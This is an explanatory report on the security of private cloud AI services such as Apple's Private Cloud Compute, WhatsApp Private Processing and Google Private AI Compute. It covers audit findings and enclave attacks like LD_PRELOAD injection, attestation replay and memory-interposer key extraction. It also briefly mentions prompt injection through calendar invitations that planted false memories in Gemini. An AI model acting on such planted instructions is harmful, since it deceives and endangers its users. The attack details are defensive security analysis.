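Most of these weaknesses hurt Apple more than its users. If a gateway received the same one-time token twice, the repeated token would show that both requests came from the same device, which could harm privacy. But Dittmar and colleagues had to restore a used token from a backup to make this happen. Apple may allow some reuse because rejecting every used token would require keeping a record of each one until it expires.

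The missing signature check doesn't let a stranger into PCC either, because the gateway still requires a valid one-time token. The check would matter if Apple began enforcing bans with the eligibility token, which it has reserved for dealing with abuse. A device that could invent a new token would escape the ban.

Another finding does concern users. The number inside a one-time token is not entirely random:

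number = SHA-256(eligibility token, salt)

SHA-256 is a standard function for calculating fingerprints, and the salt is a random value that differs for each one-time token. Anyone who has the eligibility token, the salt and the one-time token can confirm that they belong together, and so identify requests from the same device. Only the PCC server that processes a request receives all three.

The risk therefore depends on an attacker controlling a server. Such an attacker could probably link requests even without the salt, because the server receives the eligibility token, which a device reuses for many requests. If one request contains the user's name and another with the same token describes an illness, the attacker can guess that the user is ill. This doesn't identify the account, but it weakens the claim that requests can't be linked.

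Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publishing. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### A chatbot that Apple never offered

An Apple device checks PCC's servers thoroughly before sending them anything, but PCC can check much less about the device. PCC receives an anonymous token and an encrypted request, and it relies on the device to allow only approved apps to make requests.

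A Mac's owner can turn off that restriction. Dittmar and colleagues disabled two of macOS's main protections, which prevent a program from claiming permissions that Apple reserves for its own software. They then wrote a chat program that could pass any question to the Mac's PCC client. The rest of the system forwarded their questions as if they came from an Apple app.

The main obstacle was Apple's usage limit of about 1,000 requests a day per eligibility token, and heavy use could block a token for one to two months. But each device could fetch six tokens in a row before Apple refused to issue more, and PCC accepted tokens fetched by other devices. The researchers collected more than 60 tokens from several machines and used them to make over 40,000 requests, according to Dittmar and colleagues' conference slides.

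They used the requests to give the model standard exams and found it less accurate than leading competitors. They also found that its answers didn't depend on earlier questions. This is expected if the server deletes its data, but it is weak evidence of deletion, because a server could store every prompt without using it in later answers.

The chat program exposed no other user's data, so it harmed only Apple, which supplied the computing time. Apple could make such use harder by requiring each device to prove that its protections are on. It could also track heavy users more closely, but this conflicts with the purpose of the tokens, since anything that helps Apple recognize a misbehaving device can also help it recognize an ordinary one.

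According to AIUU's *Private Cloud Computeとは* (2026), Apple now officially lets outside developers use PCC through its Foundation Models framework, free of charge if they meet conditions such as having fewer than two million downloads. PCC may keep the text of a request from Apple, but the developer's app is another party with access to both the text and the answer.

### An unchecked file path

The findings about tokens did not affect the servers' own protection, but a flaw called CVE-2026-20685 did. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found it in the software that prepares a PCC server for use and described it on 31 July 2026 in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection*.

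When a server starts, a program called darwin-init downloads bundles of software and data and unpacks them into a folder. Each file in a bundle has a name that specifies where to put it. Darwin-init didn't check these names, so a malicious bundle could place files outside the folder. The program runs with the highest privileges on the server, before the services that protect users' data have started. Files that an attacker planted then would still be there when the server began to take requests.

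Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, including telemetry about its AI requests, to another machine. Telemetry consists of measurements and log records, so it isn't the same as the prompts. But PCC's design allows such records to leave a server only through controlled channels, which Selmanaj bypassed.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, limits the flaw to an attacker in "a privileged network position". The attack also involved supplying the configuration that the server loads as it starts, so a prompt alone would not be enough. The most likely attacker would be an insider or someone who had already broken into the data centre's network. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10 and no known use in real attacks.

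That rating may understate the flaw's importance for PCC, because Apple promised to protect users even from people with network administrator access. Most companies trust their own network administrators, so a flaw that requires this access is a secondary concern for them.

Remote attestation would presumably not have stopped the attack, because the mistake was in software that Apple had approved, and its measurements would have matched the log.

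Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by checking the file paths properly. The official record appeared on 18 May, more than two months before Selmanaj's account. Belfiore (2026) reported the $150,000 reward in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*.

### Whether publishing the software worked

Apple publishes PCC's software so that outsiders can find flaws its own engineers missed. Selmanaj found this one using Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs a genuine copy of the server software on a researcher's Mac. Apple released the tool to the public along with a security guide and a reward programme, as described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. At an ordinary cloud company, Selmanaj would have had to get permission to test the servers or break into them.

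The published source code contained a clue, an empty function for validating the configuration of these bundles. But attackers can read the code too, so publishing it helps users only if an honest researcher looks first.

Apple's published code checks the signature on an eligibility token, but its servers apparently skip that check. Apple releases only part of the source, and outsiders can't rebuild the finished program from it to check that they match. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the servers run the published code.

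This is correct for the source code, but the transparency log covers the finished programs. Researchers can examine those programs and know that a server with matching measurements runs them. This is slower than reading source code, because finished programs lack the names and comments that make source code readable, but an unreported change is still hard to hide indefinitely.

Outsiders cannot inspect the hardware through published software, so users depend on auditors to do it. Apple (2026) provides a report in which Ernst & Young examined Apple's account of its controls for setting up PCC servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026. According to Apple, such reports also cover the continuing checks on servers and the protection of information inside them.

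Publication also doesn't let outsiders make Apple act on what they find. Apple fixed the file path and paid for the report, but it kept the token checks that Dittmar and colleagues criticized. One explanation is that the file path threatened Apple's promise to users, while the tokens mainly affect how much computing someone can take for free.

### Into Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controls. Apple extended it to Google Cloud on 8 June 2026, according to its list of security announcements. Apple had used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models. The most demanding jobs, such as complex reasoning and using tools, now run on Nvidia graphics chips in Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple continues to run its own PCC servers.

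| | Apple's servers | Servers in Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips with a Secure Enclave | Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip |
| Who runs the data centre | Apple | Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Basis of attestation | Apple's hardware | At least two independent vendors, for any part that could leak data |
| Record of the hardware | Certificates that Apple issues after inspection | A ledger of all the Google hardware in use |

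The Google servers rely on confidential computing, which means running enclaves on cloud machines. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it, and Nvidia's extends the protection to the graphics chip. With these protections, customers normally don't need to trust the host's software. Apple decided that they weren't enough, because a malicious host can sometimes infer secrets from side channels, such as small differences in timing. Apple therefore counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and opens it to inspection, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

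Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, explained this choice at a conference in June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Krstić ranked cloud AI services from level 0, where users have only a company's promises, to level 3, which requires defences against side channels and against tampering with hardware on its way to the data centre. Apple devised this scale, so PCC unsurprisingly does well on it. But the scale is useful for comparing services because it separates the anonymity of requests (level 2) from the protection of the server.

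### Two roots of trust and a hardware ledger

A root of trust is the component that the other checks depend on, usually a chip with a secret key from its maker. Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for every component that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker who steals an Intel key would still have to defeat another vendor's check.

This lowers the risk of forged attestations, but more vendors also means more chips that can fail. Suppose that Intel, Nvidia and Google each have a 2% chance of a serious security failure in a given year, and that these failures are independent. The chance that a particular pair both fail is

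0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

But a flaw that exposes a chip's memory directly may not require a forged attestation. The chance that at least one of the three vendors fails is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

The percentages are made up, but they illustrate how the change can make PCC safer against one attack and more exposed to another. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that the Google servers have additional independent roots of trust but require users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Google supplies one of the security chips and also runs the building, so it has closer access to the machines than the other vendors. This matters because researchers had already defeated Intel's and Nvidia's attestation with physical attacks.

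A genuine Intel processor in an attacker's possession can also produce a genuine attestation, so Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. The ledger can't show that nobody has opened a listed machine.

The servers also use several security measures from Apple's own servers. A separate process handles incoming network data, and the software that runs the model restarts often. The keys for decrypting requests stay in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so an attacker who takes over the model's software would not automatically get them.

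Apple wrote that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. The announcement doesn't list which protections came late, so preview users couldn't know which ones they lacked. Apple promised a fuller technical description later in the year.

### What users now have to trust

Before June, PCC users had to trust Apple's hardware, Apple's approval of the software and the separation between Apple and the relay. They now also have to trust Intel, Nvidia and Google to build secure chips, and Google to keep intruders away from the machines. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) finds the details of the extension vague, but concludes that it will probably keep both Apple and Google from reading users' data. It may not keep out state-sponsored hackers.

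InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, on what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it wouldn't make of Apple. If PCC works as designed, Google has no readable text to hand over. A government could still order a change to the system, but Google can't approve new PCC software, so an order to add a spying function would have to go to Apple. Devices would accept the altered release only after it appeared in the public log. An order for physical access to Google's machines wouldn't show up in that log. Apple hasn't disclosed which regions host those machines, so it's hard to know whose laws apply.

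The meaning of "stateless" has also become more complicated. Apple's 2024 description promised that no user data would remain after a response. According to ConductAtlas's list of its contents, the new security guide includes an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state". The agent needs some memory to hold a conversation, so users now depend on the limits Apple sets for that memory. The guide also covers servers that check other servers on behalf of the user's device. This lets an agent use several machines, but the device no longer checks all of them itself.

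Tools create a larger problem, because an assistant can send private data to outside services even when the private server works perfectly. Cryptography Engineering describes an assistant arranging a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to learn who is free and who has an allergy, then asks an outside search service for a suitable restaurant. In doing so, it might send the service thirty facts about the guests.

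A reader objected in the comments that, according to press briefings, Apple's agents have no direct access to the internet and use an index of web information that Apple maintains. That would prevent the most obvious leak. But Siri can still act through apps, and a booking app has to send the restaurant some information. What it sends depends on the model's judgement, which attestation can't check.

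## What auditors found in WhatsApp's and Google's private AI services

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. In 2025 its owner, Meta, prepared to offer summaries of unread group chats, written by a language model on Meta's servers. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) explains why this was harder than earlier projects such as encrypted backups, where the server only had to store the data.

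Summarizing WhatsApp messages on a server sends them across a trust boundary that ordinary messages don't cross. Normally, the readable text exists only on the phones of the people in the conversation. When one of them asks for a summary, the text also exists in the memory of a computer in Meta's data centre. Meta protects it there with Private Processing, a system that resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Google released a service with the same purpose, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Meta and Google both hired outside security firms to examine their systems and published the results.

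### From a group chat to a summary

Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, traced the path of a summary request for NCC Group:

1. The phone collects an anonymous token from Meta, which serves the same purpose as Apple's tokens.
2. The user taps a button, and the phone packs up the unread messages with each sender's display name. It leaves out photos, videos and messages that have already disappeared.
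3. The phone connects to the orchestrator, an enclave on an AMD processor. The connection runs through an oblivious relay, which another company, Fastly, operates.
4. The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation. It also requires a signed proof from the internet company Cloudflare that the software's measurement is in a public log. If either check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The orchestrator passes the messages to a second enclave, where a model on an Nvidia graphics chip writes the summary.
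6. A model in a third enclave checks that the summary meets Meta's standards, and the orchestrator returns it to the phone.

The phone checks only the orchestrator, which then checks the other two enclaves on the phone's behalf. Since the messages carry their senders' names, users' privacy depends mostly on the enclaves.

### Two audits before launch

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of WhatsApp's system by the security company Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent a combined 12 working weeks on it in February 2025, assuming that the attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. They found 28 issues and checked Meta's fixes in April and May.

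| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All issues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as long, and produced 21 findings. Bakos Lang and colleagues single out three of them:

- The hypervisor could give an enclave extra network connections, through which private data could leave.
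- Cloudflare's proofs never went out of date, so an attacker could keep running an old version of the software with known flaws.
- Phones got the key for encrypting requests to Meta's gateway from Meta itself. Meta could have given one person a unique key and then recognized that person's requests, despite the relay.

Meta fixed all three.

### Four flaws that a valid attestation did not reveal

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four of the high-severity flaws in detail. Each could have caused a user's phone to send its messages to an attacker even though the attestation it received passed every check.

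**Settings loaded after the measurement.** The enclave's measurement covered its software but not a settings file that it loaded afterwards. The file could contain environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, tells Linux to load extra code into a program. A Meta insider could have used it as follows:

1. The insider adds a line to the settings file that points LD_PRELOAD to malicious code.
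2. The enclave starts, and the hardware measures the approved software.
3. The enclave reads the settings file and loads the malicious code.
4. The phone checks the measurement, which matches because the approved software has not changed.
5. The malicious code copies every message to another server.

The attestation proved that the enclave had started with the approved software, but it didn't rule out other code running there too. Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these settings, and the system rejects dangerous environment variables such as LD_PRELOAD. The second check relies on Meta knowing which variables are dangerous. Including the settings file in the measurement would avoid that problem, but then every change of settings would need a new log entry.

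**Unmeasured hardware tables.** An operating system learns about the machine's hardware from ACPI tables, which list the devices and describe how to use them. In a virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor, which the enclave is not supposed to trust. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device listed as needing access to certain areas of memory. The enclave's operating system would then have granted that access, even if those areas held messages or encryption keys.

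AMD's protection stops the hypervisor from reading the enclave's memory directly, but in this case the enclave itself would have given the attacker access. A valid attestation did not prove that the operating system had received a true description of its hardware. Meta fixed this with a custom bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) that checks the tables' signatures. Any tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

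AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware that protects its enclaves, and researchers have shown how to extract encryption keys from older versions. WhatsApp therefore required a minimum patch level, but it relied on the version number that the firmware itself supplied in the attestation report.

Suppose the app required patch level 8 and an attacker had taken over a processor at level 5. The attacker could make the firmware report level 8 and the phone would accept it, so the attestation did not prove that the firmware was recent enough to trust. AMD also signs a certificate for each processor that includes the patch level, and compromised firmware cannot forge that certificate. The app now reads the level from the certificate and compares it with a minimum written into the app's code. Raising that minimum presumably requires an app update, so people who delay updates would be exposed for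 longer.

**Attestations that an attacker could replay.** WhatsApp's attestations originally lacked the fresh random number from the phone that a sound check requires, and they had no timestamp either. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker breaks into one enclave once, and copies its attestation and the private key for its encrypted connections.
2. The attacker sets up a server anywhere in the world, with no enclave at all.
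3. When a phone connects to this server, it presents the stolen attestation.
4. The phone finds nothing wrong and sends its messages.

Trail of Bits points out that breaking into an enclave once is usually much easier than breaking into it for every connection. A stolen session key normally exposes only one connection, but here a single break-in could have worked indefinitely, because the attestation proved that a real enclave had once held the key, not that the phone was now connected to that enclave. The phone already sends a random number when it opens an encrypted connection, and Meta now includes that number in the attestation.

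Ordinary testing would easily miss flaws like these because the system runs correctly when every part works as intended. Trail of Bits recommends more negative testing, in which engineers deliberately supply bad settings or false hardware descriptions. It expects other companies' enclaves to have similar flaws.

### What Meta left unfixed

Meta chose not to fix eight of the 28 issues, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each in an appendix to the audit. The three of low severity can be worked out from Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which lists every finding:

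- The phone's own logs can include sensitive data about summaries.
- The system does not disguise the size of the model's output.
- A check on files that Meta keeps private can fail without warning.

The second resembles the packet-size leak that Microsoft's researchers found in ordinary chatbots, though a summary's length alone probably reveals little about the conversation. NCC Group also raised concerns about message length and considered some such leakage unavoidable in any practical system.

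Meta left one of NCC Group's 21 findings unfixed because it had further development planned, and accepted the risk of four others. Three of those four were low-risk and one was informational.

The remaining high-severity work matters more, because outsiders still could not rebuild the enclave software from public source code to confirm that it matched what Meta was running. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta publish more of the source code and commit to a maximum delay before releasing each new version for inspection. They also recommend another review once Meta finishes the system that checks Nvidia's graphics chips.

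According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, users for now have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Meta shows some private files, such as model weights, only to companies that have signed confidentiality agreements.

### How Google's systems check the enclaves

Google uses Private AI Compute for features that need more computing power than a phone has. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, these include summaries of recordings and Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones. Like the Apple and Meta services, Private AI Compute uses outside relays and anonymous tokens.

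The main difference from WhatsApp is who checks the servers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, audited the system for NCC Group and describe this chain:

1. Google builds a public key into the phone's software. The matching private key stays in Keystore, a Google service that uses keys on behalf of approved programs.
2. The phone sets up an encrypted connection that only a system with access to the private key can read.
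3. The server that receives the request runs in an enclave. It sends its attestation to Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network.
4. Borg Prime checks the attestation and issues a signed token that is valid for a limited time.
5. The server presents this token to Keystore, which then performs the decryption it needs.
6. The server passes the request to other protected servers and to Google's own AI chips. Each server has a token from Borg Prime, and the servers check one another's tokens before they exchange data.

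The phone trusts the key because Google promises to let only genuine enclaves use it. This protects well against a single dishonest administrator, who would have to defeat Borg Prime, Keystore or the AI chips, each with its own safeguards, but it does little to protect against Google itself. If Borg Prime issued a token to an altered server that copied every request, the phone would still receive the right key and would not detect the change. An Apple device, by contrast, compares the server's measurements with a public log before it sends a request.

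Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides otherwise. They consider this exception unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the unencrypted text, so it could always build in a hidden way to copy it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, would solve this in theory but is far too slow for a language model. Dividing the calculation among several companies, so that none could read the data alone, is also impractical.

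This argument is convincing for the chips but less so for Borg Prime. Hiding a spying function in a chip requires designing and manufacturing a new one, whereas a false token requires only a software change inside Google. A public log that phones check would expose the software change, though not the altered chip. The auditors write that they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had omitted, but NCC Group had examined a phone-side check in WhatsApp that same year. Meta also buys its enclave hardware from AMD and Nvidia, so it does not make the chips that its service runs on.

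### A timing leak in the relay

NCC Group spent 100 person-days auditing Google's system between the spring and autumn of 2025, including 15 on the public report. The audit did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that runs the enclaves, so trust in those parts must be based on other evidence.

One of the most notable findings concerned the relay that hides users' network addresses. A relay can remove an address from a request, but the request still leaves shortly after it arrives. An attacker who sees when a particular phone contacts the relay, and when requests reach Google, may be able to match them. How hard this is depends on the traffic:

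possible matches = requests per second × uncertainty in seconds

Suppose the attacker can predict the delay to within 0.02 seconds. At 5,000 requests per second there are about 100 possible matches, but at 50 per second there is only about one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a busy relay hides people better than a quiet one.

NCC Group rated the leak as hard to exploit. Google replied that requests from many users add enough noise to make matching difficult. This is reasonable for a busy service, but its reply gives no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well the noise protects users at quiet times. Even a successful match would reveal who sent a request but not its contents, unless the attacker had also broken into a server.

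The auditors also found ways to overload parts of the system, though this would not expose anyone's data. In addition, the software that sets up encrypted sessions did not take the complete opening exchange into account, which could allow some attacks on the connection. NCC Group rated the overall risk as low but could not determine how exploitable the weakness was.

### Google's plan to keep memories on the server

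Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical description published with the service, calls the system "ephemeral by design". The servers discard a user's data when each session ends, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot steal data from earlier sessions.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a change to this on 23 September. Google wants assistants to remember earlier conversations and continue them on other devices. For example, someone could view assembly instructions through smart glasses and later bring them up on a laptop. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that such examples show what the design could do and are not yet products.

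Each user's memory would sit in a separate encrypted store, with the keys only on the user's devices. When the assistant needs the memory, the device opens an encrypted connection to an enclave. The enclave decrypts the data, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the store again.

Google could therefore no longer promise that its servers keep nothing, so it now promises that it cannot read what they keep. If the design works, someone who steals the storage disks gets only encrypted data. But the enclave has to read the memory to use it, so it must temporarily have the key or an equivalent. Under the old design, an attacker who broke into an enclave could read the requests it was handling at the time. With memory, the attacker could also read any earlier conversations the enclave had opened, perhaps going back years.

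Memory also makes prompt injection more persistent. The attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations and phone notifications included planting false information in its long-term memory. Encryption would not prevent this, because the enclave would save the false information along with the user's real history.

Google has made progress on outside verification. In 2025 it published fingerprints of its server programs, and Pixel owners could see in their network logs when a request had used the service. It also promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. In September 2026, according to Pogorelec, Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software, a new technical description and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

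That would address the main weakness in the 2025 design, since the phone would no longer depend entirely on Borg Prime. It would still require trust in Google's chips, and a fingerprint is useful only if outsiders can also examine the program it belongs to.

### Whether enclaves preserve end-to-end encryption

EFF doubts that better enclaves can resolve the conflict between AI features and encrypted messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, write that encrypted messaging promises that only the participants can read a conversation. Encryption helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the company cannot read it, although nobody can guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone. Once a company's server processes the text, the distinction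 between the participants and the company begins to blur, and they argue that enclaves do not restore it.

The four flaws in WhatsApp support this argument. They could have exposed messages sent for a summary, because an enclave in Meta's data centre decrypts those messages, and a mistake in one settings file can reveal them. None of the flaws would have exposed an ordinary WhatsApp message in transit, because those messages are end-to-end encrypted and Meta's servers do not have the keys.

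In an article, the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, also describes AI systems as a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of encrypted messages. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by the article's author, says confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. The post recommends running any AI on the user's device. This avoids sending messages to a server but limits the user to a model that fits in the phone's memory.

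The auditors are more favourable. Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI features, "but only with rigorous attention to implementation details". It regards the flaws as mistakes in Meta's implementation rather than evidence that enclaves cannot work. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. NCC Group places WhatsApp's system at "the leading edge of what is currently possible".

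A good argument for the auditors' position is that WhatsApp users already trust Meta to write the app that encrypts and displays their messages. A malicious update could send every conversation to Meta before encrypting it. On this view, the enclave extends that trust. But researchers can take apart the app on their own phones, and they cannot do that with a server in Meta's building. The public log would narrow this difference only if outsiders could examine everything the enclave runs, which they cannot yet do.

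The auditors are right that an enclave is much safer than an ordinary server, but as EFF says, it does not provide the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption. Someone who would otherwise paste a group chat into a normal chatbot gains a lot from Private Processing, while a journalist whose source chose WhatsApp for its encryption has good reason not to use the service.

The source, however, does not control the journalist's phone. EFF wants messaging apps to let users switch AI features off, and wants AI built into a device to be kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. NCC Group confirmed from WhatsApp's code that only the user can start a summary. But when one member of a group taps the button, that person's phone sends everyone else's messages.

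### How much a paid audit can prove

Meta and Google paid for these audits and agreed what they would cover, but Trail of Bits still reported eight serious issues. The audits' limited time and scope are stronger reasons for caution than the companies' involvement. Hess and colleagues did not test physical tampering, Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitoring or the firmware from AMD and Nvidia, and they did not fully analyse the open-source software that runs the model.

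An audit also describes a system at one moment. Most of the Trail of Bits work took place in February 2025 and covered summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Meta had announced Side Chat, which will let people ask its AI about a conversation without interrupting it. A chat assistant handles more varied requests than a summary button does, so the earlier results may not apply to Side Chat.

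Two independent audits offer a rough way to estimate how much both missed:

total issues ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

As a hypothetical example, if ten issues appeared in both WhatsApp audits, the estimated total would be 28 × 21 / 10, or about 59. The auditors would have found 39 different issues between them, leaving about 20 undiscovered. The formula assumes that every issue is equally easy to find. Some are much harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher.

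Recent break-ins at smaller companies show that a flaw can survive repeated reviews. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI, which runs models in enclaves. NEAR AI had not set a password on the administrative controls of SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the company's proxy to reach those controls and run malicious code.

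Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reported the missing password in August. They did not find the flaw in the proxy or realize that the controls could be used to run code. An attestation would presumably not have revealed the problem, because the vulnerable program was the approved one. Trail of Bits had not fully examined this kind of software at Meta.

At another provider, Phala, the server that attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller also describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells access to models in enclaves. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so Venice's server could replace it with its own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw since March.

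These were not paid audits, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Meta's and Google's systems have had far more expert attention, so they are probably safer. Still, Miller's examples are a reason to prefer continuous outside inspection to a single favourable report. Miller recommends keeping public records of attestations and software changes, so that researchers who learn of a new flaw can check which servers ran the affected code and when.

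## Physical attacks on the hardware that enclaves rely on

The Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's AI servers did not cover physical tampering. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can record or change the data passing through.

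Enclaves keep much of their data in those modules, so the processor encrypts the data when writing it and decrypts it when reading it back. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's SGX makes enclaves for single programs.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attacked | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |
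| Cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard | Physical access; under 45 minutes | Physical access and control of the operating system; about 15 minutes |
| What the researchers obtained | The ability to read and change SGX's protected memory | A key for signing SGX attestations | Keys for signing SGX and TDX attestations; signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |

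*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer made from second-hand equipment and notes that earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. KU Leuven gives the price of Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives that of WireTap. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual gives the times in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks affected only the third generation of its Xeon server processors, while TEE.fail also affects later generations.

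### Recognizing a value without decrypting it

These processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the value, its address and a key, so the same value at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize when it repeats.

Suppose a program processes a secret number in pieces. Each piece is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the program writes each one to the same address.

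| Value written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the interposer records | 7C | E1 | 39 | B4 |

If the interposer records 39, 7C, 39, the observer knows that the first and third pieces are equal. If the program also wrote 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the same location in a known order during setup, the observer can match every encrypted value to its original and read the pieces as 2, 0, 2. As base-4 digits, these give 2 × 16 + 0 × 4 + 2 = 34.

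Chuang and colleagues used the same idea against the Intel software that signs attestations. It picks a fresh secret number k for each signature, and the parts of a signature obey

s × k = z + r × d

Here d is the private key, z is a fingerprint of the message, and r and s make up the signature. Only k and d are secret. If z = 8, r = 5, s = 2 and k = 34, as above, then 2 × 34 = 8 + 5d, so d = 12. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only remainders, but knowing k still reveals d, so a single signature was enough to recover the key.

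If the encryption also depended on a counter that changed at every write, it would give a different result each time and the table would be useless. Intel's older SGX for personal computers used such a counter but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel dropped this protection in the server version to support up to 1 TB.

### One stolen key, any number of false servers

Intel certifies a key in each of its processors, and that key certifies the keys used to sign attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker who has the key can forge any attestation, even for a computer that has no enclave.

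A user's phone would not detect the forgery, because the forger copies the phone's random number and an approved measurement from the public log into the statement, and the signature traces back to Intel. The phone therefore encrypts the prompt with the forger's public key. TEE.fail describes a forged TDX statement with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The forger still has to get users to connect to the false server. This is easiest for a dishonest operator, the party enclaves are supposed to protect users from.

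The attack also worked against services that run models on NVIDIA's confidential graphics chips. Such a service can show users one attestation for the processor and another for the graphics chip. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running software in TDX enclaves. They forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Software in a real enclave could have rejected the NVIDIA attestation, but there was no enclave. A chat page for a language model passed both checks while running with no protection. Making NVIDIA's chip more secure would not have prevented this, because the attack didn't rely on a flaw in it.

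On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, though not AMD's attestation keys. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the traffic to the memory modules.

### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption is not meant to stop such physical attacks, as it had written in 2021, and that it would not issue an official vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept to that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors.

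Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on newer Xeons, against attacks like Battering RAM, which makes two addresses point to the same memory. Integrity checks detect altered data, so they would presumably do little against TEE.fail, where the interposer only reads memory traffic.

Both companies had excluded such attacks in advance, so neither broke a promise, but the exclusion is still awkward for customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the design relies on the cloud company to look after the hardware but treats the hypervisor the company runs as untrusted. Customers are therefore protected from the company's software, but not from the company itself.

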